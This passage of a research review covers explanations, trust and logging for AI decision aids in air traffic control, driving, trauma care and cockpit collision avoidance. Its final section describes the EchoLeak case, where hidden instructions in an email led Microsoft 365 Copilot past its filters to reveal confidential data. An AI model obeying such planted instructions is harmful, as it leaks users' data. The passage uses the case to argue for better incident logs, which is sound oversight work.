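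With the aid, participants identified the hostile ship and its behaviour in 75% of rounds, compared with about 50% for unaided people in earlier experiments. The explanatory sentence had no significant effect on accuracy or on the number of moves, which was 16.5 with it and 15.1 without. When the aid was wrong, participants who saw the sentence followed it 74% of the time and those who didn't followed it 68% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. The sentence raised participants' trust in the aid.

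The one-sentence explanation also added very little time. When it first appeared, the average pause between moves rose from 1.7 to 2.3 seconds. The sentence was about 15 words long, which would take nearly four seconds to read at four words a second. Participants probably skimmed it or picked out a few words, so the delay may have been short only because they gave it little attention.

Patton and colleagues suggest two reasons why the sentence didn't help. Keeping track of six moving ships is demanding, and reading may have competed for the same mental effort. Participants may also not have needed the sentence because they could already see what it described. Once they had picked the right ship, they named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time. Similarly, a controller would not need to be told that Flights A and B are converging if their radar tracks made it obvious.

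### Advice before and after the person's own answer

Changing when the advice appears can also save time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), crowd workers prescribed medicines to fictional aliens by applying rules to the aliens' symptoms. Participants under time pressure saw a timer count down from 60 seconds on each puzzle. It turned red at zero, but they could still answer. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Each explanation gave an intermediate symptom that led to the AI's choice.

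In the main experiment, 316 participants worked for 20 minutes, with or without the timer. Some saw the advice immediately, some had to give their own answer first, some had no AI, and the rest got a random mixture. The scores below are out of 1, and choosing an inferior medicine earned half a point. Overreliance is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that the participant followed.

| | Seconds per puzzle | Score | Overreliance |
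|---|---|---|---|
| Timer, no AI | 44 | 0.51 | – |
| Timer, advice first | 41 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Timer, own answer first | 55 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| No timer, advice first | 76 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| No timer, own answer first | 79 | 0.79 | 0.36 |

Without the timer, it made little difference when the advice came. With the timer, early advice saved 14 seconds a puzzle at about the same accuracy, but people followed more of the AI's mistakes. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues also looked at participants in the mixed group who tended to overrely on the AI. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these participants scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. This suggests that the extra seconds can be worthwhile for some people, although they would take up nearly all the time of a controller with 15 seconds to spare.

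Every participant who received advice also received the explanation, so the experiment didn't measure how much time the explanation alone took. Participants with early advice were about as fast as those with no AI and far more accurate, so a recommendation with a short reason need not take longer than working alone.

In a smaller experiment with 159 participants, the same researchers switched the timer on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked under time pressure, they kept up the pace when the timer was off. Operators who learn a fast way of handling advice during a rush may also keep using it in quieter periods, when they have time to read more.

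#### Trauma clinicians

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six American health systems, all trained in trauma care. Each worked online through 12 cases based on real resuscitations of injured children and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A voiceover lasting 73 to 108 seconds described the injury and the examination, and the clinicians had until 30 seconds after it ended to answer.

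Participants had no support in three cases. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voiceover reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also added a risk estimate and recommendations when the voiceover finished. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

With information and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times those with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, they were 1.26 times those with no support (0.79 to 1.98), which is compatible with no effect. The difference between the two displays was not significant, so the result doesn't show that adding recommendations to information improves accuracy. Neither display changed how long the clinicians took.

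In 134 of the 408 decisions for which Mastrianni and colleagues had prepared a recommendation, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. A correct recommendation turned a wrong answer into a right one only 15 times. Another reason for caution about the size of the benefit is that, among answers clinicians settled on while the voiceover was still running, 64% were correct in the recommendation cases and 55% in the information-only cases, although the two displays were identical until it ended. So few clinicians changed their answers afterwards that the recommendations can explain only part of this gap.

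The early answers suggest that any AI advice in an emergency is hard to time, because the AI gets its information no sooner than the team does. If it waits for the full examination, people have often decided already, but if it recommends something sooner, it has less information and will be wrong more often. Two earlier studies that Mastrianni and colleagues cite suggest that under time pressure, it matters more whether people see the AI's prediction before or after giving their own answer. When the prediction came first, people with less time stayed closer to it even when it was wrong. When people answered first, those with less time were less willing to change their answer.

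The running list of findings avoids this problem because it grows as the clinician listens. Clinicians said they used it to check their reasoning and keep track of details that are easy to lose in a spoken report. But no group saw the recommendations without the list, so we can't tell how much the list contributed to the improvement.

### Whether cutting the explanation saves time

These experiments are evidence against cutting explanations by default. People with the fuller vehicle displays usually decided faster, and the trauma clinicians took no longer with support than without it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes similar results in other tasks. When operators had more transparent displays, they responded faster to system upsets, and uninhabited aircraft made quicker evasive manoeuvres. In one of the studies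 it covers, participants also rejected more of the wrong advice. EASA's statement that users in time-critical situations get no benefit from a real-time explanation is therefore too broad.

How far this objection applies depends on the form of the explanation. In an earlier experiment by the Australian group, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), people also made faster decisions and had a lower workload with a fuller display. The researchers think this was because they used icons and graphs. Other studies had typically used text, and in some earlier work more transparency had slowed decisions. But the studies differ in other ways too, and none of the experiments described here compared the same reasons shown as a picture and as a paragraph, or an eight-word explanation with a sixty-word one.

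Still, the difference makes sense, because the bar graphs replaced sums that participants would otherwise have had to do, while a written rationale often adds to the operator's work. The evidence is good enough to keep a visual cue that operators can take in at a glance, but it doesn't support putting a 120-word rationale on a controller's screen.

Laboratory time limits are also more generous than they look, because participants in the vehicle task were already facing the screen, had no one to talk to and could spend all 25 seconds on a single decision. That is comparable to the controller with a 40-second window, who has about 27 seconds to read and decide, but not to a conflict spotted late or a pilot who has to start a climb within five seconds. In the 12-second condition, the shortest of these tests, the fuller display did not make up for the lost time. Tatasciore and colleagues report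 that a fuller display also failed to offset the harm when participants had a second task to do by hand. These experiments provide no evidence for or against showing only the action when people have just a few seconds, so the case for doing so rests on calculations of the time available.

Most participants were students or crowd workers, and it is hard to predict how experts would differ. An experienced controller checks a conflict quickly, so an explanation can save less checking time. But the controller also knows where to look and may take in a cue faster than a student. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists studies with experts in nuclear power plant control, ship navigation, soldier manoeuvring and the supervision of automated driving. These studies generally found better performance with more transparency.

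Individual differences may matter as much as expertise. A follow-up, *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), suggests that how well people can use such information depends on how well they can control their attention. Maas, Dilling and Happel point out that little research in acute care examines how decision support affects a team's decisions as the team makes them, and the clinicians in the trauma experiment worked alone at a computer.

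The aids in these experiments were also wrong far more often than would be acceptable in a cockpit. The Recommender failed on 20 to 25% of missions, and participants were told to expect mistakes. In the group's 2023 experiment, the fuller display helped people reject wrong advice when the aid's reliability was low, but not when it was high. This is a serious limitation because operational aids should be highly reliable.

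## Whether trust survives when the explanation is short, late or absent

Operators who are given fewer reasons could decide just as well and still come to distrust the system. They might then override its good advice or switch it off. The most direct tests come from research on automated driving, where a car that can't handle the road ahead asks the driver to take over within seconds, and researchers can vary when the driver learns why.

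### Drivers who learned the reason early, late or never

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich had 40 people ride in a simulated self-driving car and asked them to take over three times, for causes that were not all equally obvious. Half received an explanation after each takeover, and the rest received none. Those with explanations felt more strongly that they understood the system and its reasons for handing over, but the explanations did not raise their trust in the car or their acceptance of it.

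Participants without explanations trusted the car as much after each takeover as before it, so there was no lost trust for a late explanation to restore. Trust fell only among participants who received explanations, after roadworks had forced a takeover. Drivers can see roadworks, so perhaps they mainly learned from the explanation that the car couldn't handle something simple. If so, trusting the car less may have been reasonable.

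The experiment had only 20 people in each group. At that size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

The Munich result does not support EASA's idea that explaining afterwards can reinforce trust. Participants did feel better informed, but people can feel informed without being so. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) showed 225 people online a takeover at a construction site, with displays ranging from a bare warning to detailed data. Information improved participants' ratings, but abstract information did not improve their score on an objective test of situation awareness.

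Explanations seem to increase trust more when they come early. In a simulator experiment by Du and colleagues (2019), 32 people each experienced a car that explained its action beforehand, one that explained it afterwards and one that gave no explanation. In another version, the driver could approve or reject the action after hearing the reason. Trust was higher when the explanation came before the action, while anxiety and workload did not differ. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) cites this result and a similar one by Haspiel and colleagues (2018), and recommends explaining before the car acts.

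An early explanation gives drivers a warning as well as a reason. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) tested the two separately. The 23 participants, aged 21 to 29, played a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car approached a construction zone and another vehicle nearby drove dangerously. A beep 15 seconds before the zone signalled that they had to take over. In some drives, a spoken explanation followed the beep. The car could also announce the handover 15 seconds before the beep, with or without the reasons.

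Thirteen participants ranked early notice with reasons first, and 16 ranked the bare beep last. But early notice without reasons ranked almost as high, averaging 1.87 against 1.70, and the difference was not significant. So participants mainly wanted more time. Trust scores did not differ significantly between the four versions. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the pandemic stopped the experiment at about half its planned size and each person tried each version only once.

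Listening to the reasons also took time. In English, one of the spoken explanations is 35 words long and would last 14 seconds at two and a half words a second. If it starts after the beep, that is nearly all the time available to take over. One participant reported that the explanation distracted them and they forgot to take over. Even when the message came early, eight people found it too long or too full of information. On a 20-point scale, participants rated time pressure at 2.5 with early notice alone, 5.4 with early notice and reasons, and 6.6 with the beep alone.

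A much shorter reason can work better. Koo and colleagues (2015), whose experiment Avetisyan and colleagues summarise, studied a car that braked suddenly for an obstacle. Before braking, it could give the reason ("obstacle ahead"), describe its action ("the car is braking") or do both. The reason improved drivers' understanding, trust and performance. Drivers told only that the car was braking drove worse, because they tried to take back control without understanding why it had acted. Both messages together produced the safest driving but the highest workload.

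This is evidence against always reducing a message to the action. When a system acts by itself and has room for only two words, they should probably give the reason. Drivers can feel a car braking, so announcing it adds little, while "obstacle ahead" adds useful information and takes half a second to read. An aid that only advises is different, because a controller doesn't know what it recommends until it displays the instruction.

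Adding more detail to an explanation does not keep raising trust. In an experiment by Avetisyan and colleagues, 340 American drivers watched videos of an automated car in six situations. Some saw no explanation. The rest learned what the car had detected, what it had detected and what that meant, or both of those and what would happen next. Trust was highest among drivers who learned what the car had detected and what that meant, but their workload was also higher. Avetisyan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explaining causes raised trust most when people perceived little risk. Such explanations may therefore raise trust less in time-critical work, where the risk is often obvious.

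### A record of good performance

If explanations add so little, trust may come mostly from watching a system work. Psychologists at Ulm University tested this by repeatedly measuring trust on a seven-point scale during simulated motorway drives. Their first experiment had 31 participants. Among those whose car worked without a fault, average trust rose from 4.88 before the main drive to 5.72 after seven automated overtaking manoeuvres.

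In the other group, the car signalled a malfunction halfway through, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. These participants had received no explanation of why such faults occur, but a few minutes of good performance restored their trust. It fell from 5.69 to 5.06 after the malfunction, recovered to 5.74 after the next overtaking manoeuvre and ended at 5.99.

Requests to take over had a less consistent effect on trust. The first lowered it briefly. After another request at the end of the drive, trust fell in both groups and had not recovered one manoeuvre later. In the group without a malfunction, it fell from 5.72 to 5.02. The experiment ended there, and trust might have recovered with more driving.

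Nobody was in danger when the simulated car stopped, and the participants had used the system for less than an hour. A controller whose aid had nearly caused a collision might take much longer to trust it again. A system that rarely acts is also slow to build a good record, since a pilot may go a whole year without hearing a collision alarm.

### Explaining the system before the event

In their second experiment, the Ulm psychologists also tested explanations given before the drive. They told some participants that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. These participants also experienced such a stop during practice. The rest were told only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

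When the system malfunctioned, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among the 11 people without the fuller preparation, but only from 5.75 to 5.67 among the 12 who had it. Hearing about the weakness in advance had not significantly lowered initial trust. This suggests that operators can learn how a system fails without trusting it less at the start, and will then lose less trust when it does fail.

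The result is promising, but the evidence is weak. A significant drop in one small group and a non-significant drop in another do not prove that the groups differed. The prepared group had both heard the explanation and practised a malfunction, so the practice alone could have produced the benefit. By the end, the two groups' trust was almost identical, at 5.96 and 5.90.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) looked at what people do with an automated aid as well as how much they trust it. In their first experiment, 72 students steered a simulated ship away from another vessel with help from an aid called Caskade. Once Caskade gave its recommendation, they had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a manoeuvre. It recommended a turn in 32 scenarios and chose the wrong direction in four of them.

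Before starting, the students learned that Caskade weighed the distance between the ships, the length of the detour and the rules of the sea, which generally favour turning right. They followed 72% of its correct turn recommendations, compared with 66% in an earlier study without this explanation. The increase came mainly from left turns, which appear to break the rules. Students followed 61% of these, up from 48%. Knowing that the aid had considered the rule may have made them more willing to accept an exception to it.

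However, the earlier version of Caskade had not taken the rules into account, so the algorithm had changed as well as the explanation, and better advice could have caused some of the increase. Pharmer and colleagues also report safer distances between the ships in one part of the paper and no improvement in another, so the benefit to safety is uncertain.

The second experiment, with 56 students, added a live explanation. Everyone learned the three criteria beforehand, and half also saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation, which ranged from 65% to 80%. This figure fell as the problems got harder and errors became more common, but seeing it did not significantly change how often students followed the advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted the aid. With eight seconds to act, students may have found the general explanation they already had more useful than a number they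 had to interpret, though the experiments don't compare the two directly.

### Commands without reasons in the cockpit

Airline pilots have followed unexplained commands from a machine for decades. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which uses fixed rules rather than machine learning, tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If a collision threatens, it issues a "resolution advisory", such as a command to climb. Crews usually receive a traffic warning first and can see the other aircraft on a display. But TCAS gives no reason for choosing a climb over a descent, so their understanding has to come from training.

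Crews don't follow commands from TCAS, the airborne collision-avoidance system, as reliably as one might expect. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* reports on a EUROCONTROL study of radar data from nine million flight hours. Crews followed 38% of the commands and, in 58% of cases, did not follow them or flew the opposite way. Twelve seconds after the command, many more were flying correctly, but almost a third still were not. The *IFATCA IFALPA joint statement on TCAS*, from the international federations of controllers and pilots, puts the share that manoeuvred in the opposite direction at 34%. Opposite manoeuvres are especially dangerous because two aircraft with TCAS coordinate their commands, so a crew that descends when it should climb may follow the other aircraft down.

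The figure of 58% overstates outright refusal. The study counted a climb or descent in the right direction as "not followed" if it was too slow, according to the slides *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020). The airline association IATA describes a strict and a more lenient method of scoring compliance, so different programmes can produce quite different rates. In the United States, the business aviation association NBAA (2012) reported that pilots complied with 65 to 70% of commands that required a manoeuvre.

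Pilots' own reports are more favourable. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, which covered the five years to 2017, about 15% of the pilots who had received a command had been involved in an event where the crew did not follow it. Part of the gap arises because the survey counts pilots and the radar study counts commands. Some crews may also believe they complied when they climbed too late or too slowly, and a question about trust would not reveal this.

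Some non-compliance is deliberate. According to NBAA, American guidance allows pilots to disregard a command if they have definitely sighted the other aircraft, but the compliance data don't show why pilots didn't comply. A crew relying on sight may be looking at the wrong aircraft or misjudge its path. Pilots may also receive a conflicting instruction from a controller. In 2002, the crew of a Russian airliner over Überlingen in Germany continued a descent that a controller had ordered, although TCAS was commanding them to climb. They collided with a cargo aircraft whose crew was obeying its own TCAS command to descend, and 71 people died.

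The pilots needed to know which command took priority, which pilots can learn before they fly, so a longer message might not have saved them. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when it contradicts a controller. This is the simplest form of prior explanation, a rule pilots can apply when they have no time to reason about which command to obey.

Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested ways to improve compliance with airline pilots in a simulator. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of the time that a command was active, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. Changes to the traffic display had no significant effect, but a training programme was effective. This suggests that preparation helps more than adding information to the screen, although the display changes were not necessarily explanations. Airbus has taken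 another approach, adding functions that reduce the number of alerts and help the crew fly the commanded manoeuvre.

TCAS shows that operators can accept a system as part of the job and still fail to follow it when it matters. It does not show that missing reasons cause these failures, because nobody has compared the same commands with and without reasons in service. An organisation that introduces a new AI aid that gives commands without reasons can't assume pilots will follow them just because the aid is usually right. It will have to measure whether they do, as EUROCONTROL did for TCAS.

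### Why preserving trust is not enough

Better explanations go with slightly higher trust across many kinds of system. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2, so differences in explainability account for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in trust. They call the link "moderate" in the abstract and weak in the results, and weak is more accurate. About 78% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular control room.

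If explanations contribute so little to trust, shortening them should reduce trust only slightly. The main objection is that trust is the wrong thing to preserve, because an operator can trust a system as much as before and still be less able to notice when it is wrong.

Suppose the controller's aid displays only the recommended turn, and the controller trusts it because it has been right 98% of the time for a year. Then a new pattern of routes reduces its accuracy to 80%. The wrong instructions look just like correct ones, and most flights that receive them still pass safely because other aircraft happen to be out of the way. A questionnaire might show no loss of trust for weeks, even though that trust is based on the aid's record under the old routes.

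Trust is also only loosely related to what people do, so a designer can't infer reliance from a trust score. In Pharmer and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between trust and following the aid ranged from 0.45 to 0.67, which means trust accounted for 20% to 45% of the variation in compliance. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, in which people who trusted automation more were not significantly more likely to depend on it.

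Even counting how often people follow the aid can mislead. Pharmer and colleagues describe their students as better calibrated partly because their compliance had moved closer to Caskade's 87.5% reliability on turns. But consider a student who follows exactly 87.5% of the turns, choosing at random which ones to reject. With only left and right to choose from, this student picks the correct direction with a probability of

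$$0.875^2 + 0.125^2 \approx 0.78.$$

Always following Caskade would give 0.875. Rejecting some advice helps only if people reject wrong advice more often than right advice. In the first experiment, the students followed 72% of the correct turns and 68% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell them apart. In the earlier study, people followed 85% of the wrong turns, but the drop to 68% is weak evidence of an improvement because there were only four errors per person and the algorithm was different.

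Explanations can raise trust without helping people judge when to rely on the AI's advice. In Patton and colleagues' ship-tracking experiment, the written reason raised average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7, but participants who saw it were no better at resisting wrong advice. A trust questionnaire alone would have made the display look successful.

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, a 2026 paper by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, suggests how this can happen. In an online experiment, 200 people estimated prices with help from an AI, with or without an explanation of which features had influenced its estimate. The researchers counted how often people abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Greater transparency was directly associated with fewer of these mistakes. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for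 the decision, and both of these were associated with more mistakes.

These opposing effects may explain why many experiments find that explanations make little difference overall. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker, because Matschak and colleagues assigned people to receive explanations but could only measure their trust and sense of responsibility. People who tend to accept wrong answers may also tend to rate an AI highly. Estimating prices is also very different from deciding within seconds whether to turn an aircraft.

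Most of the driving experiments can't settle the objection, because their main outcome was trust and they gave people no wrong advice to reject.

| Study | Rated trust | Counted how often people followed the system | Included wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich takeover experiment | Yes | No | No |
| Du and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Wiehr and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Avetisyan and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
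| Ulm motorway experiments | Yes | No | No, but the car malfunctioned |
| Pharmer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patton and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Matschak and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EUROCONTROL radar study | No | Yes | Not assessed |

Trust still matters despite this objection, because operators who trust an aid too little will reject correct advice or stop using it. Once they trust it enough to use it, raising their trust further doesn't improve safety unless they also get better at spotting its errors.

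The driving studies make it plausible that operators will keep trusting a system that explains little during the event, provided it works well and they know its weaknesses beforehand. The studies don't show that operators will catch its mistakes. Testing that requires planting errors in a simulator, because real ones are too rare. If an aid is wrong once in 100 instructions, a controller who handles 200 instructions will encounter about two errors, too few to judge whether the controller's reliance on the aid matches its reliability.

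## What the log must record

What people can learn from an aid's rare errors depends on the log, which contains only what engineers decided to record beforehand.

Suppose the aid displays "Turn Flight A left 20, B same level", the controller gives the instruction, and a supervisor later finds that Flight B was 2,000 feet higher all along. The aid may have received the wrong level for Flight B, or received the right one and processed it incorrectly. The controller may have missed the mistake, or wanted the turn for another reason. These possibilities call for different remedies, and each part of the log helps rule some of them out.

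| Part of the log | In the controller example | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and stop | Recording runs whenever the aid runs | Did the aid find no conflict, or was it off? |
| Synchronised clocks | Aid, radar, radio and screen share one time | Did the controller speak before or after the message appeared? |
| Inputs as the model received them | Flight B at level 340 | Was the fault in the data or the model? |
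| Output and confidence | Turn left 20 degrees, 70% | Did the aid signal any doubt? |
| Model and software version | Version numbers and settings | Which other installations have the same fault? |
| Operating-domain warnings | "Outside tested traffic density", with start and end times | Did the aid detect that conditions were unfamiliar? |
| The operator's display | Exact wording, and when it appeared and disappeared | Could the controller have spotted the fault? |
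| The operator's actions | The spoken instruction and any inputs at the desk | Did the controller follow the aid or override it? |

### Details that decide whether the record is usable

Radar, radio and the aid may each have their own recorder, and the clocks can drift apart. Suppose the aid's clock is four seconds slow, so a message that appears at 14:02:14 is logged at 14:02:10. If the radio recorder correctly shows the controller starting to speak at 14:02:12, the controller will seem to have followed the message, despite having chosen the turn before it appeared. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on AI system logging, leaves developers to choose and justify a suitable accuracy for timestamps. For a 40-second window, an error of a tenth of a second would do no harm.

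Engineers should record the inputs immediately before they enter the model. Between the radar and the model, other software may smooth the tracks, fill gaps and convert units. Suppose the radar gives Flight B's level as 360, but the conversion software passes 340 to the model. If the log contains only the radar data, it will show 360, and the turn will look like a fault in the model. An investigator also needs the exact inputs to run the model again. If the log includes the radar data as well, the investigator can find where the wrong value came from.

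The logged output should include the options the aid rejected, with their scores, because a narrow choice between two turns suggests a different problem from a confident mistake. Attributions usually don't need to be logged, since software can calculate them later from the inputs and the model version. But the log should include any attribution the aid displayed. If it came from only 200 noisy runs, a later calculation might rank the inputs differently, and nobody could tell which reason the controller had seen.

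Recording the exact wording matters most when an aid shortens its messages under time pressure. An investigator who assumes the controller was shown the 22-word version will blame the controller for missing a fault that the shorter version left out. Even a perfect record of the display can't show that the controller read the message.

A controller whose action matches the AI's advice didn't necessarily rely on it, because they may have already planned the same turn. The timing of their response can help show whether they had. In this example, it takes about 5 seconds to notice a message, so a controller who starts speaking one second after it appears had probably already decided.

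### EASA's objectives for recording

EASA covers the log in two objectives, EXP-08 and EXP-09. Developers should build monitors that test whether the system's inputs are within the operating domain, its outputs are within the expected performance limits, and its confidence is high enough. Under EXP-08, they should record the results.

The input monitor has to check the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. For example, every aircraft's speed might be within the tested limits while the sector contains far more slow aircraft than any test did. An investigator could work this out later from the inputs, but would need the monitor's record to find out whether the aid had detected it at the time.

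EXP-09 calls for a means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after the operation, how the system behaved and interacted with its user. Recording should start automatically, no later than the AI starts, and continue at least until the AI stops. The log then includes periods when the AI gave no advice, which is essential if it missed a conflict.

EASA gives three purposes for this recording:

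- **Safety monitoring by the user organisation.** An airline or air traffic service checks whether people are using the system safely and whether its precautions work. Airlines already do this by analysing data from routine flights.
- **Continuing assessment by the developer.** The developer looks for unexpected behaviour and for problems in how the system works with people or other equipment. One example is drift, where the inputs in service gradually move away from those the developer had assumed.
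- **Accident and incident investigation.** Official safety investigators combine the log with other recordings to reconstruct the sequence of events.

The user organisation and the developer have the same requirements. The data must show each deviation from expected behaviour and its nature, time and, where applicable, severity. They must also be able to use the data to reconstruct the inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it. They need to collect data over long periods and process some of it automatically to find trends, but they don't need a recorder that can survive a crash.

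Investigators need the full sequence of inputs and outputs, and enough information to tell when cooperation between the user and the system broke down. EASA accepts that this may require recording voices, or images of what the user did at the workstation. An airborne system needs a crashworthy memory that investigators can find, and can read even if it is damaged. Any recorder used for investigations must keep its data for long periods without power. For all three purposes, people need tools and documentation to make the data readable.

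Monitoring for deviations works only if somebody has defined the expected behaviour. A 20-degree left turn for two crossing aircraft looks normal, so a log that kept only flagged deviations could omit the case where the aid misread Flight B's level. The investigators' requirements are therefore the better starting point for a controller's aid, and the other two groups can use the same data. EASA allows one recorder to serve several purposes and often prefers a dedicated recorder to one built into the AI system. A separate recorder can also keep running if the AI software fails.

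### Thin and rich logs in vehicles

A log's purpose limits its later use. For example, UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping in road vehicles, requires a data storage system that records when the automation switched on or off, how the driver took over, and when the car asked the driver to take over or started an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry has a date and a time to the second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version.

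This log contains little detail, but it is good for establishing who was in control. Suppose a car hits a stationary truck and the driver says the automation was on. The entries can confirm that, and can also show that the car neither issued a takeover request nor started an emergency manoeuvre. They don't include the camera images or the list of objects the software had detected, so an investigator can't tell whether the car failed to detect the truck or detected it but misclassified it as a bridge and ignored it.

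The crash data recorder, also called an event data recorder, covers the physical event in more detail. It stores values such as speed, braking and the change of speed in the impact. American rules long specified five seconds of data before a crash, at two samples a second. In December 2024, the regulator decided to extend this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. The longer recording is more likely to include the start of the driver's response. But it still describes only what the car did, and an automated car may have misidentified an object long before it braked.

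In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of a flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and internal state so that investigators could find out why the system acted as it did. This proposal is the closest to what graded explanation needs, but only some systems produce reasons that can be recorded. A rule-based planner can record which rule it applied, but for a neural network it is more practical to store the inputs, model version and outputs, and leave investigators to work out the explanation later.

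### Rolling buffers and event triggers

A rich log takes up more space, but for a controller's aid the amount is modest. Suppose one snapshot of the traffic and the aid's state takes 50 kilobytes and the recorder saves one every second. An 8-hour shift then produces

$$50\ \text{kB} \times 3600 \times 8 = 1{,}440{,}000\ \text{kB} = 1.44\ \text{GB}.$$

A centre with 40 such positions running day and night would produce about 63 terabytes a year, which an ordinary data centre can store. The recorder should save displayed messages and spoken instructions as separate timestamped entries, since a message could appear and disappear between two snapshots.

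Video needs far more storage. Eight high-definition cameras on an automated car, recording uncompressed at 30 frames a second, generate about 1.5 gigabytes every second, more than the log of the controller's entire shift. Designers can compress the video, but they may also need a rolling buffer, a fixed amount of memory in which new data replaces the oldest. When something important happens, a trigger makes the recorder copy the buffer to permanent storage before new data overwrites it. A ten-minute buffer for the controller's aid would need only 30 megabytes.

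If a trigger stores the five minutes before an event and the two minutes after, each event takes 21 megabytes. For the controller's aid, twenty events in a shift would take 420 megabytes, about one gigabyte less than recording everything. That saving does not justify the risk of losing a whole event when the trigger misses it.

Crash data recorders illustrate the risk. A common trigger is a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h and carries them along, the car's speed changes by only

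$$\frac{75 \times 50}{1500 + 75} \approx 2.4\ \text{km/h}.$$

A recorder with no other trigger would save nothing, although the pedestrian might have died.

An aid's triggers can fail for a similar reason. Suppose the recorder saves data only when two aircraft come too close. If the aid gives a bad instruction but Flight B happens to climb out of the way, the buffer overwrites the evidence. A trigger based on the aid's confidence would miss mistakes made with high confidence, and one based on the conflicts it detects would miss those it overlooks. At least one trigger should therefore come from outside the AI, such as an independent radar-based conflict alarm. The recorder should also save some periods at random so that analysts can compare failures with normal operation.

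The buffer can also be too short. If the tracking software confused two aircraft 20 minutes before the conflict, a ten-minute buffer contains the effects of that error but not the error itself. ISO/IEC warns that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and that what is important can change later. This is a good reason to record continuously when storage is cheap enough.

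### The international logging standard

The ISO/IEC draft allows both continuous and triggered logging and makes risk the main basis for deciding what to log. Triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks and drift, and the draft groups them under normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Developers must justify their criteria for relevant events and specify what the system does if the log memory fills up. The memory requirement matters in a long emergency because a full log would lose the end of the event if recording stopped, or the beginning if new data overwrote old data.

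According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, the information to log includes error codes and their severity, retries, fallback measures, recovery steps, timestamps and component identifiers. This information is better suited to explaining a software failure than a wrong left turn. The turn produces no error code, so a developer could log every software error and still be unable to explain it.

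The standard was close to completion in mid-2026. Voting on the draft, numbered 24970, ended in February, and Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that it had reached the final-draft stage. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier enquiry stage. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but lists the European version as a final draft. The year in that title doesn't establish that the standard has been published, and the final text may differ from the 2025 draft.

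The European standard is meant to help companies meet Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. VDE says the European standard refers to the international one for help with the logging itself.

### Activity logs for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using software tools such as databases and web browsers. At two tool calls a second, it could take 80 actions in the controller's 40-second window, far more than anyone could read about in that time. OpenAI has proposed giving users a ledger of an agent's actions that they can check without having to approve every step. This is another form of graded explanation, and it works only if the ledger is complete.

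*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including the software that connects the model to its tools. The log would contain the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any web pages or files the model received, its written reasoning, its actions, and the tools' responses. Timestamps and identifiers connect these entries. To reconstruct an incident, investigators also need the model's exact version and settings, including the random seed, a number that lets them repeat the model's random choices.

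The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows why logs need this detail. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had failed to stop the attack, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To investigate further, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's written reasoning.

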